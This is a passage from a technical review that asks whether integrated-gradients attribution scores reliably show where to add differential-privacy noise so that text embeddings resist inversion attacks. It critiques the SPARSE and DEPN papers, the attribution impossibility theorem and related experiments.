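Adding noise to a suppressor gives some protection. If $\eta$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, destroying $x_2$ cuts the attacker's accuracy from 100% to 84%, because the attacker can no longer remove the disturbance from $x_1$. Destroying $x_1$ instead cuts it to chance, 50%. The average absolute scores are about 1.17 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$, so they rank the two correctly but greatly understate the difference in protection. It is an open question how often this matters for real embeddings.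 According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the effect is hard to estimate in practice and may differ considerably between applications.

### Scores that depend on the axes

In the earlier case, a secret shifts all 768 dimensions of an embedding by the same small amount. Suppose the embedding is $x=su$, where every entry of $u$ is $1/\sqrt{768}$, and the attack model computes $f=u\cdot x=s$. With a zero baseline, each dimension gets exactly 1/768 of the total score, so there is no small set of dimensions to perturb.

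Rotating the axes so that the first one points along $u$ gives the first dimension the whole score, although the text, the model's answers and the leak are all unchanged. IG can also score a direction without rotating anything. For a direction $v$ of length 1, Scheffel and Sihag (2026), in *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap*, use the formula

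$$\mathrm{IG}_v=\big(v\cdot(x-x')\big)\,\big(v\cdot\bar g\big),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient along the path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The first factor is the distance the input moves along $v$, and the second is the model's average sensitivity to such movement. If $v$ is one of the axes, this is the ordinary IG score. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the scores add up to the same total, $f(x)-f(x')$.

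The formula shows that we can learn little about concentration from one text's scores. If $v$ points along $\bar g$, that direction always receives the entire total. By a standard result in linear algebra, there is always another choice of axes that gives every coordinate an equal share. So when a few dimensions dominate the scores for one text, the choice of axes may be as responsible as the text. The pattern becomes informative when the same axes, fixed in advance, concentrate the scores across many texts.

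Scheffel and Sihag studied a trained network that estimates a person's age from the thickness of 68 brain regions. They applied it to 464 people with mild cognitive impairment, some of whom had deposits of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. The gap between estimated and actual age grew 0.375 years per year faster in people with amyloid than in those without it. No region accounted for more than 7.7% of this difference when they used the regions as axes, but the leading direction accounted for 83.2% when they instead used directions in which the regions vary together.

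A defender who finds such a direction can add noise only along it. If hiding the secret takes noise of variance $\sigma^2$ along $u$, noise confined to $u$ has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$. Independent noise of equal size in all 768 dimensions needs an expected squared length of $768\sigma^2$ to have the same effect along $u$. The defender can't find the smaller noise from a list with one score per dimension, because the list doesn't show which dimensions vary together.

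### High scores where small noise does nothing

IG scores can also mislead when a function saturates. For the earlier function that rises until its input reaches 1 and then stays flat, IG gives an input of 2 a score of 1, even though small changes there have no effect. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 brings that input below 1 in fewer than one draw in 2,000, so it almost never affects the output.

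With two dimensions, the scores can rank the targets for small noise in the wrong order. Consider

$$f=\min(x_1,1)+\tfrac12x_2$$

at the input (2, 1). The scores are 1 and ½, so a defender would add more noise to the first dimension. Small noise there does nothing, while small noise on the second dimension changes the output straight away. Only noise large enough to push $x_1$ below 1 would make the first dimension worth perturbing. In this model the score of 1 correctly predicts what happens if $x_1$ goes all the way back to zero, but noise rarely moves a dimension all the way to its baseline.

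### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of failure is general. They consider someone who wants to know how a model's output responds when one dimension moves by up to some distance δ from its current value. The person sees only the attribution scores and has to decide between two possibilities, for example that the output stays flat or that it rises. The theorem makes three assumptions:

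- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each dimension, each dimension's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP both qualify.
- The baseline lies outside the range of values in question.
- The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour near the input, it contains models that behave that way there and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

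The result concerns two probabilities. Sensitivity is the chance that the person says "rises" when the output does rise, and specificity is the chance that they say "flat" when it is flat. Both are worst cases over all models in the class. For every rule that uses only the scores,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and says "rises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which add up to 1. "No better than random guessing" refers to this sum and doesn't mean that half of all conclusions about real models are wrong.

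The proof builds models that get the same score and behave differently. If a model depends on only one dimension, completeness forces that dimension's score to equal $f(x)-f(x')$. The score therefore fixes the difference between the outputs at two points and leaves the function free everywhere else. Three functions of one input, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, are enough to show the idea:

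| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | IG score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x,\,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(0,\,2x-3)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $\min(4x/3,\;5-2x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Near 2, the first function is flat, the second rises and the third falls. A rule that uses only the score has to treat all three alike. If it answers "rises" with probability $p$, it is right about the second function with probability $p$ and about the first with probability $1-p$. The general proof makes the scores match for any two behaviours by adjusting the function's slope far from the input.

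The theorem rules out inferring a model's local behaviour solely from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, but IG has both.

The plain gradient does distinguish the three functions, because it is the slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can settle whether an output is sensitive to a dimension if the changes are small enough, but it has limits for larger changes. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. They prove that a gradient at one point is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if the model's gradients and curvature are low, or if the explanation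 comes with a guarantee that it holds throughout a neighbourhood. Their proofs cover gradients and SHAP but not IG.

### Typical models and trained models

A worst case can be rare. For example, for models of the form $f=ax^2-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the IG score at an input of 1 with a zero baseline is $a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between ½ and 1, so the sign of the score would wrongly predict whether a small increase in the input raises or lowers the output for about 15% of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse models of this type and report an error rate above 25% for methods that average over a spread of baselines. These rates are high for such simple models, but well below the 50% expected from guessing.

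Bilodeau and colleagues also acknowledge that real training data and learning algorithms may give models a structure that makes attribution work better than the theorem suggests. Nobody trains an attack model to mislead IG, and many are simple. For a linear classifier, dividing each dimension's IG score by the difference between its value and its baseline value gives that dimension's exact weight, and the effect of any noise can be calculated from the weights. Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that explanation methods applied after training can succeed, but that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

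To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether attribution methods could be used to tell if raising the input increases the output, and if the output is unusually sensitive to that input. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient and two other local methods often did better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

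These results weaken the reply that IG works better on trained models than on the theorem's models. But the tests were about small changes to one input (a single pixel, for the images), which saturation makes the hardest case for IG. A defender adds noise to many dimensions at once, often in large amounts, and IG could still help choose those dimensions as a group.

### Evaluating the model directly

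Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model many times. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input, and someone wants to detect a change of at least ε within a range δ. Testing $n$ random points never gives a false alarm, and finds a real change with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

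With $L=1$, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model detect the change 92% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that similar reliability requires about 20,000 runs for ten dimensions that vary together. The same calculation gives about $10^{306}$ runs for 768 dimensions, so an exhaustive search of an embedding space is impossible.

A defender can more easily use random sampling to estimate how much a given kind of noise reduces an attack's success on average. The precision of this estimate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Ten thousand independent noisy embeddings are enough to estimate a success rate to within about one percentage point.

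Scheffel and Sihag checked their scores directly by rerunning the network on altered scans. IG had attributed 0.312 of the 0.375 years per year to the leading direction and 0.063 to all the others together. When they kept only the leading direction in every scan, the difference was 0.296. When they removed only that direction, the difference was 0.062. Completeness alone doesn't guarantee such agreement, because removing one direction can change how the network responds to the others. The check confirms what this network uses, but another network could still find the same information elsewhere in the scans.

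For embeddings, the equivalent check is to add the same amount of noise separately to the highest-scoring dimensions, to randomly chosen ones and to the lowest-scoring ones. If, at the noise level the defender plans to use, the attack model does far worse when the highest-scoring dimensions are noised, the scores predict how that model responds to noise. Saturation would show up as high-scoring dimensions where the noise has little effect.

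Testing for redundancy requires training new attack models, because the original model's scores don't show whether dimensions it doesn't use also carry the secret. The defender has to delete the high-scoring dimensions, train a new attacker on the rest, and compare it with one trained after deleting the same number of random dimensions. If the first attacker's accuracy falls close to chance while the second still succeeds, the scores have identified dimensions that these attackers need. If both succeed, the remaining dimensions still contain the secret, either in copies or along a direction spread over many dimensions. To tell these apart, the defender can look for a few directions whose removal stops newly trained attackers even though removing the same number of single dimensions doesn't.

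## The direct test: noise guided by integrated gradients against text reconstruction

Tsai and colleagues presented SPARSE at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It estimates how strongly each embedding dimension responds to a list of sensitive words, then puts most of its noise on the most responsive dimensions. The standard version doesn't need access to an attack model or use integrated gradients (IG). A white-box variant, SPARSE-WB, assumes the defender can see inside the attacker's model. It uses IG to compute its scores on the attack model used to attempt the reconstruction. Both versions turn scores into noise in the same way, so comparing them with each other and with uniform noise directly tests IG as a guide to where to add noise.

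### Learning which dimensions respond to a word

The defender lists words to protect, such as disease names, and collects sentences that contain them. They make a second set by deleting those words, so "The patient has diabetes" becomes "The patient has". They then embed both sets and train a small neural network to tell the embeddings apart.

This classifier sees each embedding only through a mask, a list of numbers $m_1,\dots,m_n$ between 0 and 1 that multiply the dimensions one by one. A mask value of 0 hides a dimension completely. Training adjusts the mask and the classifier together to minimise

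$$\text{classification error}+\lambda\cdot(\text{expected share of dimensions with a nonzero mask value}).$$

The second term charges for every dimension that the mask lets through, so training should keep only those the classifier needs.

Gradient-based training can't adjust a mask of exact zeros and ones, because a switch has no slope. Tsai and colleagues use a standard workaround, the hard concrete distribution. For each dimension, training draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

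$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta_i}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha_i\Big)\right),\qquad m_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s_i-0.1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training learns $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. Stretching $s_i$ slightly beyond that range and cutting off the ends makes exact zeros and ones common, while the values in between still have a gradient. After training, the defender drops the random part and uses $s_i=\sigma(\log\alpha_i)$. A $\log\alpha_i$ of 3 then gives a mask value of 1, a $\log\alpha_i$ of 0 gives 0.5, and a $\log\alpha_i$ of −3 gives 0. Training on 10,000 sentences took 25 minutes.

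Because one sentence in each pair has a word deleted, the classifier can succeed by detecting a shorter or ungrammatical sentence, and the mask may mark dimensions that respond to those differences. Replacing the disease with a different one would be a cleaner contrast. It would also better match the defender's goal, which is usually to hide the particular disease and not the fact that the sentence names one.

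The penalty on open dimensions causes another problem when two dimensions carry the same information. It pushes the mask to close one of them, which then gets almost no noise.

### From scores to noise

SPARSE adds noise with the Mahalanobis mechanism, which changes how the generalized Laplace mechanism measures the length of a noise vector. It releases $M(x)=x+Z$, where

$$Z \text{ has density proportional to } e^{-\varepsilon\lVert z\rVert_M},\qquad \lVert z\rVert_M=\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z},\qquad \Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(m_1+\delta,\dots,m_n+\delta).$$

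The defender first rescales the mask so that its values add up to $n$. The constant δ, one millionth, keeps $\Sigma$ invertible where the mask is zero. Because the formula divides by $\Sigma$, a step counts as shorter in a dimension with a larger mask value, so large noise is more probable there.

Drawing the noise takes four steps:

1. Draw $n$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.
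2. Divide the resulting vector by its length, which gives a random direction $X$.
3. Draw a length $Y$ from a Gamma distribution with shape $n$ and scale $1/\varepsilon$.
4. Return $Z=Y\,\Sigma^{1/2}X$, which multiplies dimension $i$ of $YX$ by $\sqrt{m_i+\delta}$.

The typical noise in dimension $i$ is therefore $\sqrt{(n+1)(m_i+\delta)}/\varepsilon$. Apart from the tiny δ, the expected squared length is $n(n+1)/\varepsilon^2$, the same as for uniform noise, so the mechanism redistributes the noise without changing the total. For example, suppose a mask keeps 77 of 768 dimensions at 1 and sets the rest to 0. Rescaling raises each 1 to about 10. Each of the 77 dimensions then gets about 3.2 times as much noise as under the uniform mechanism, and each of the others gets a thousandth as much. The mechanism satisfies metric local differential privacy, but only for distances measured with $\lVert\cdot\rVert_M$,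 so the same ε does not give the same guarantee as under uniform noise.

The mechanism that Tsai and colleagues present as new has the same name as one that Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues published in *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (2020), and nearly the same definition and sampling steps. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) credits Xu and colleagues with bringing the mechanism to text. Their $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word embeddings, scaled to keep the total noise the same and optionally blended with uniform noise. It contains no sensitivity scores and stretches the noise along the directions in which words differ most.

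That alone greatly changed how often words were replaced. At ε = 10, uniform noise left a word unchanged in 69 of 100 draws on average, and the stretched noise left it unchanged in 30. Accuracy at classifying tweets and text messages didn't differ significantly. Changing a word more often doesn't necessarily make it safe from an attacker, but an improvement over uniform noise isn't enough to show that sensitivity scores caused it.

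### Taking the scores from the attacker's model

For SPARSE-WB, Tsai and colleagues compute IG for each sensitive word, from the attack model's output back to the embedding. They then use the attribution scores in place of the mask. They don't state the baseline, the number of steps, or whether they scored each text separately or averaged over many. They also don't specify which single number they took as the output of Vec2Text, which generates whole sentences.

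They don't explain how they handled negative scores either, although $\Sigma$ can't contain negative entries. Suppose four dimensions score 0.6, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. Taking absolute values, rescaling them to add up to 4 and taking square roots gives noise of 1.55, 1.10, 0.63 and almost 0 times the uniform amount. Setting negative scores to zero first gives 1.85, 0, 0.76 and 0. The dimension that scored −0.3 gets more than the uniform amount under one rule and practically nothing under the other. Anyone reproducing SPARSE-WB would have to guess which rule it uses.

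It is also unclear whether Tsai and colleagues ran both of Vec2Text's models, the inverter that makes the first guess and the corrector. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, retrained both after finding that the original experiments had left out the last layer of GTR-base. They then exactly recovered 90% of 32-token test passages not seen in training. Tsai and colleagues link only to The Information Engineering Lab's inverter, *vec2text_gtr-base-st_inversion*, and don't mention the lab's matching corrector, *vec2text_gtr-base-st_corrector*. They also describe the attack as based on GPT-2, whereas Elaasar and Lopes describe both parts as T5 models.

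If the experiments used the inverter alone, they measured leakage against the weaker half of the attack. In tests by Morris and colleagues, the inverter's first guess never reproduced a 32-token passage exactly. One of SPARSE's clinical examples looks like such a first guess. The attack on the unprotected embedding finds all three of a patient's conditions but lists them in reverse order, which is the kind of mistake the corrector is meant to fix. IG also suits the inverter better, because the full attack chooses words between rounds and no gradient passes through that choice.

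### Results

The table below adds results for the mask and IG to the earlier ones for uniform noise. The embeddings (GTR-base), the attack (Vec2Text) and the measures of leakage and usefulness are the same. Without noise, leakage is 60.09% and usefulness is 74.25 on STS12 (sentence similarity), and they are 77.35% and 33.56 on FIQA (financial search).

| Dataset | ε | Leakage, uniform | Leakage, mask | Leakage, IG | Usefulness, uniform | Usefulness, mask | Usefulness, IG |
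|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 5 | 7.36 | 4.34 | 1.43 | 29.28 | 34.12 | 40.92 |
| STS12 | 10 | 22.34 | 19.31 | 12.01 | 60.72 | 65.27 | 67.45 |
| STS12 | 20 | 38.17 | 36.98 | 33.67 | 72.47 | 73.25 | 74.01 |
| STS12 | 30 | 44.74 | 43.81 | 42.95 | 73.68 | 74.04 | 74.13 |
| STS12 | 40 | 48.48 | 47.54 | 47.13 | 73.98 | 74.15 | 74.10 |
| FIQA | 5 | 12.56 | 8.48 | 3.03 | 10.64 | 14.87 | 14.58 |
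| FIQA | 10 | 35.17 | 31.62 | 22.35 | 21.74 | 23.45 | 26.46 |
| FIQA | 20 | 55.69 | 53.41 | 51.27 | 32.22 | 32.65 | 32.87 |
| FIQA | 30 | 64.12 | 63.51 | 62.70 | 33.24 | 33.58 | 33.55 |
| FIQA | 40 | 68.85 | 68.13 | 67.92 | 33.50 | 33.85 | 33.58 |

IG noise gives the lowest leakage in all ten rows, but the mask keeps the embedding slightly more useful on STS12 at ε = 40 and on FIQA at ε = 5, 30 and 40. The gap in leakage is large under strong noise and nearly disappears under weak noise. On FIQA at ε = 40, leakage under IG noise and uniform noise differs by less than one percentage point, and the leakage for uniform noise has a standard deviation of 1.26 points over five runs. Tsai and colleagues give no standard deviations for SPARSE-WB.

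A defender cares about the leakage at a given level of usefulness, so comparing rows with equal ε understates the benefit on STS12. Usefulness is about 74.0 with uniform noise at ε = 40, the mask at ε = 30 and IG at ε = 20, but leakage is 48% with uniform noise, 44% with the mask and 34% with IG. The benefit is smaller on FIQA, where at a search quality of about 33.5, leakage is 69% with uniform noise, 64% with the mask and 63% with IG. On both datasets, the attacker still recovers a large share of the sensitive words from embeddings that work as well as the originals.

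Leakage also counts only the words in a single reconstruction. Tsai and colleagues report a second measure, the average probability that the attack model assigns to the true sensitive words. Compared with uniform noise on STS12 at ε = 5, the mask cuts leakage by 41% but this probability by only 4%, from 6.70% to 6.41%. The mask might hinder an attacker who generates many candidate sentences much less than the leakage figures suggest. Tsai and colleagues don't report this probability for the IG version.

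The usefulness scores on STS12 have a standard deviation of 0.00 over five runs at every ε. With 5,342 sentence pairs, fresh noise at ε = 10 should shift the correlation by more than half a point between runs. The runs probably reused the same noise when measuring usefulness, so small differences between these scores deserve little weight.

### The mask on other data and against other attacks

Tsai and colleagues tested the mask much more widely than the IG version. On a set of questions from Quora, at ε = 10, the mask reduced leakage to 34%, from 57% with uniform noise, and raised search quality from 70 to 82. On clinical notes at the same ε, leakage of the patient's sex fell from 43% to 28%, but leakage of age fell only from 32% to 29%.

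Their own figures contradict their conclusion that SPARSE does better at every noise level on every dataset. On STS14, another set of rated sentence pairs, the mask leaks more than uniform noise from ε = 20 upwards, with leakage of 9.5% against 8.6% at ε = 20 and 14.7% against 11.2% at ε = 30. On NFCorpus, a medical search collection, the mask at ε = 5 lowers search quality from 23.7 to 19.9, although it cuts leakage from 7.8% to 0.7%. STS14 contains only 41 distinct sensitive words and NFCorpus only 13, so a few words can decide the result.

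The choice of attack matters more. These are the leakage figures on STS12 at ε = 5:

| Attack | No noise | Uniform noise | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | 60.1 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| GEIA | 25.3 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| MLC | 53.2 | 19.4 | 17.6 |

Vec2Text is the strongest attack on clean embeddings but the weakest on noisy ones. MLC, which only predicts which words occur, recovers four times as many sensitive words as Vec2Text from embeddings protected by the mask. SPARSE-WB's 1.43% leakage therefore comes from the attack that noise disrupts most. A real attacker could use MLC instead, and nobody knows how much it would recover from the same embeddings.

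### The size of the noise

The printed sampling steps can't have produced the reported results if the embeddings had length 1. With $n=768$ and ε = 10, the expected length of uniform noise is $n/\varepsilon=76.8$, or about 2.8 in each dimension. This noise is so much larger than an embedding of length 1 that the cosine similarity of two noisy embeddings would depend almost entirely on chance, yet the reported usefulness on STS12 is still 60.72.

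Other experiments support this. *ALGEN* (2025), which introduced the attack of that name, reports sentiment classification accuracy on GTR embeddings of 85.5% without noise, 76% with Gaussian noise of size 0.1, and 49%, no better than chance, with noise of size 1. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes noise of 0.1 per dimension as enough to make embeddings unusable.

Either the embeddings in SPARSE's experiments were dozens of times longer than 1, or the noise was dozens of times smaller than the formula gives. Tsai and colleagues don't state the scale. Their pilot study suggests the embeddings were short, because even the most responsive tenth of dimensions changed by only about 0.04 when sensitive words were added or removed. The discrepancy doesn't bias the comparison between methods if they all used the same scale. But a developer who copies ε = 10 and applies the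 printed formula to unit-length embeddings will get useless vectors.

The total amount of noise also needs checking, because the usefulness figures are surprisingly good. Suppose both texts in a pair, with embeddings $x$ and $y$, receive independent noise with variance $v_i$ in dimension $i$. The variance of the error in their dot product is then approximately

$$\sum_i v_i^2+\sum_i v_i\,(x_i^2+y_i^2).$$

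For a fixed total amount of noise, the first sum is smallest when every $v_i$ is equal. Putting all the noise on a tenth of the dimensions makes the sum ten times larger. This sum dominates once the noise vector is clearly longer than the embedding, and the steep loss of usefulness at ε = 5 suggests that it was. If so, uneven noise should damage similarity scores more than uniform noise, but the reported usefulness rises from 29 to 34 with the mask and to 41 with IG.

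One possible explanation is that the noise fell on different dimensions in the two texts, which could happen if the defender scored each text separately. Another is that the uneven noise was smaller in total than the rescaling implies. Tsai and colleagues don't report the measured length of the noise under each method, which would help settle the question.

### Is it an upper bound?

Tsai and colleagues call SPARSE-WB an empirical upper bound, the best SPARSE could do with perfect knowledge of which dimensions are sensitive. They conclude that its success verifies their hypothesis that sensitive information is in specific dimensions, and that the mask comes close to this upper bound.

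IG scores don't give the most disruptive noise even for a very simple attack model. Take an output of $3x_1+x_2$, the embedding (1, 1) and a zero baseline. The IG scores are 3 and 1. If the total noise variance is 2, the variance that each way of placing it causes in the output is:

| Placement of the noise | Variance of the output |
|---|---|
| Equal in both dimensions | 10 |
| In proportion to IG scores | 14 |
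| All on the first dimension | 18 |
| All along the direction (3, 1) | 20 |

SPARSE-WB corresponds to the second row. The last row requires a $\Sigma$ with nonzero off-diagonal entries, which the Mahalanobis mechanism allows but SPARSE doesn't use. The two most disruptive placements are also the easiest for a new attacker to avoid, because each leaves some dimension or direction without noise. The best placement therefore depends on how the attacker can respond, and a bound that ignores those responses doesn't bound protection.

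SPARSE's results include a mask that beats the supposed limit. Tsai and colleagues tried five values of λ, the weight on the penalty for open dimensions. On STS12, the mask with λ = 0.01 and ε = 20 had a leakage of 1.37% and a usefulness of 43.25, both better than IG's 1.43% and 40.92 at ε = 5. On FIQA, the same mask had a leakage of 1.93% and a usefulness of 17.44, compared with 3.03% and 14.58 for IG.

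However, the results these figures come from are hard to reconcile with the method. Doubling ε halves the noise, so usefulness should climb back towards 74.25. With λ = 0.01 it barely rises, from 43.25 at ε = 20 to 44.38 at ε = 40. With λ = 0.0001 and ε = 40, leakage is 62.90%, higher than the 60.09% for embeddings with no noise, and usefulness falls to 60.79. The paper also contradicts itself about λ. In the main text, larger values mean stronger regularization, but in a caption, smaller values do. The printed penalty also has a minus sign that would reward open dimensions. Until someone reruns these tests, they cast doubt on the claim of an upper bound but don't reliably refute it.

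The mask comes close to IG partly because the noise is weak. Tsai and colleagues stress the small gaps between the mask and IG at ε = 20, 30 and 40, but uniform noise is also close to IG at ε = 30 and 40. A better measure is the share of the leakage gap between uniform noise and IG that the mask closes. At ε = 10, where that gap is widest, the mask closes 29% of it on STS12 and 28% on FIQA.

Leakage fell while usefulness stayed at least as high as with uniform noise. If the methods added equal amounts of noise, this attack and these tasks seem to depend on partly different dimensions. But disrupting the model that produced the scores doesn't show that other dimensions are free of the sensitive information.

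### The missing controls

Of the missing controls, shuffling the IG scores would be the easiest to run. The defender keeps the list of IG scores for a text, assigns them to dimensions at random and adds noise as before. The total noise and its unevenness stay the same, and only its placement changes. If leakage stayed near 1.43%, the unevenness would explain the result, whereas a rise to 7% or more would show that the placement matters. The mask can't serve as this control because it differs from IG in both the placement and the unevenness of the noise.

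Replacing IG with simpler scores would show whether the path from the baseline contributes anything. The plain gradient at the embedding, or that gradient multiplied by the embedding, requires the same access to the attacker's model but only one gradient computation instead of 20 to 300. SPARSE-WB's advantage over the mask could come entirely from that access, in which case any reasonable gradient method would have the same advantage. A covariance matrix like that of Xu and colleagues would also be a useful comparison, since it uses no information about sensitive words or attackers.

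Tsai and colleagues also don't make clear whether they trained the attacker on noise from SPARSE-WB. They trained Vec2Text for 50 further epochs on embeddings with each kind of noise, but they name only uniform noise, the mask and a third method called PurMech. If the attacker in that test had never seen IG-shaped noise, some of the drop in leakage may have occurred because the noise was unfamiliar, not because it hid information. If they did retrain the attacker, they would need to say whether they computed the IG scores before or after retraining, because retraining can change which dimensions the model uses.

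Finally, SPARSE-WB computes its scores for each sensitive word, so a defender who knows which words to protect could instead edit the text before embedding it. Tsai and colleagues compared such edits with the mask, but not with SPARSE-WB. Replacing each sensitive word in STS12 with another of the same category left usefulness at 64.46, compared with 40.92 for IG at ε = 5. Blanking out the words in FIQA left it at 21.24, compared with 14.58 for IG. They assumed that editing reduces leakage to zero, which is optimistic because the rest of a sentence can reveal a word. IG does better than these edits at ε = 10, but with leakage of 12% on STS12 and 22% on FIQA.

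They nevertheless rank SPARSE above editing, based on the ratio of the reduction in leakage to the loss of usefulness. On STS12, the mask at ε = 20 scores 23, and the edits score between 4 and 6. Weak noise can score highly because the loss of usefulness, the denominator, can be tiny. Uniform noise at ε = 40 would score 43, almost twice as much as the mask, even though 48% of the sensitive words would still leak.

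## Experiments on whether high-scoring dimensions hold the information

In SPARSE's experiments, adding noise to high-scoring dimensions disrupted the attack, but an attack can fail even when another could recover the information. The best experiments on where information is located come from research on the internal vectors of language models, where a single coordinate is called a neuron. Most of that research concerns grammar or memorised text, so its methods apply to text embeddings better than its numerical results do.

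### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a verb's tense, from a model's internal vectors. They rank the dimensions by how much the probe relies on them, then show that the same probe still predicts well from the top-ranked dimensions alone. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that this tests the ranking and the classifier together, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in the other.

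They separated the two by giving every ranking to two classifiers. They used 768-dimensional word vectors from three layers of M-BERT, a multilingual language model, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. They compared three ways of ranking the dimensions:

- Linear: train a linear classifier and rank the dimensions by the size of their weights.
- Gaussian: fit bell curves to the dimensions' values, then repeatedly add whichever dimension most improves a classifier built on those curves.
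- Probeless: average the vectors for each value of the attribute, such as past and present, and rank the dimensions by how far the averages differ. This needs no classifier.

They used each ranking forwards and in reverse, added a random ranking, and tested all seven with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier.

For either classifier, the forward ranking usually beat the random one, and the random one beat the reversed one, so the rankings put informative dimensions near the top. But in about half of the 156 combinations, one classifier with a random or reversed ranking beat the other classifier with its own forward ranking. This was partly because the Gaussian classifier was better at memorising arbitrary labels for individual words.

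The reversed rankings show a risk for a defender. Low-ranked dimensions get little noise, but a suitable classifier could often infer the attribute from enough of them.

### Encoded and used information

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the ranked dimensions and measured how the model's word predictions changed. Setting dimensions to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most combinations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. Zeroing the lowest-ranked dimensions sometimes had a larger effect than zeroing the highest-ranked ones. The remaining dimensions, or the neighbouring words, probably supplied the missing information.

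Shifting the dimensions worked much better than zeroing them. To change a verb's tense, they moved the top-ranked dimensions from the average for one tense towards the average for another, with larger steps for higher-ranked dimensions. They counted a prediction as a success if the model kept the word and changed only the attribute, for example from "sleeps" to "slept". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 dimensions from the probeless ranking succeeded in 37% of predictions, while zeroing the same 50 never succeeded.

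The table gives the success rate in layer 12 at the point where shifting more dimensions stopped helping, and the number of dimensions shifted by then.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was best for reading an attribute from a few dimensions but worst for controlling the model in all three rows. The dimensions that encode an attribute most legibly only partly overlap with the ones the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov didn't test IG, but IG scores describe the information a model uses, and an attacker who can train a new model only needs the information to be encoded in the embedding.

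### DEPN: switching off high-scoring neurons

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied IG to a related problem, the memorisation of private text by a language model. They trained BERT-base on emails from the energy company Enron and picked 20 phone numbers that it had memorised. They then scored the 36,864 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, which earlier research had identified as a store of facts.

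They used a baseline of zero and 20 steps, with the private text's probability as the output. As printed, their formula varies one neuron and holds the others at their actual values, whereas ordinary IG varies all the inputs together. The integral therefore equals the change in output from setting that neuron alone to zero, so the scores miss joint effects and don't add up to a meaningful total.

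Wu and colleagues then counted how many private texts had each neuron among their highest-scoring ones, and set the 200 neurons with the highest counts to zero. They measured leakage by exposure, which depends on how highly the model ranks the true phone number among all possible ones. An exposure of $e$ means the true number ranks in the top $1/2^e$ of the candidates.

Average exposure fell from 15.74 to 9.78, or from about the top 1 in 55,000 to the top 1 in 880. A BERT model not trained on the emails scored 1.58, so a lot of the memorised information was still accessible. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.11. Training with differential privacy reduced exposure much further, to 3.12, but raised perplexity to 5.43. Wu and colleagues also report a small improvement for names, but the values they give, 1.21 and 1.15, are above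 1, the maximum their measure's definition allows.

A random control weakens the case for localisation. In that comparison, exposure started at 15.54. Switching off the chosen neurons reduced it by 5.76, while switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it by 3.06, or 53% as much, with no change in perplexity. The scores helped, but the drop from 15.74 to 9.78, taken alone, overstates their effect by about a factor of two.

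The edit had much less effect when the prompt changed, which further weakens the case. The phone numbers in this test followed the words "Contact me at" in the training data. With that prompt, the edit reduced exposure from 12.52 to 9.77. With "My phone number is", exposure fell only from 13.41 to 12.96, and with "You can call me at", from 13.04 to 12.84. The better reading seems to be that the chosen neurons helped the model answer one phrasing, and that the phone numbers were still available through others. Wu and colleagues instead describe the result as robustness because exposure fell with all three prompts.

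The method also scaled badly. For 1,000 phone numbers, switching off 2,000 neurons reduced exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03 and raised perplexity to 3.81.

A later paper with the same aim, *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025), looks for neurons that have high attribution scores in every language tested. Such neurons are less likely to depend on one phrasing. But the selection still relies on attribution, so it needs an independent check of whether the neurons hold the information.

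### Tests with a known answer

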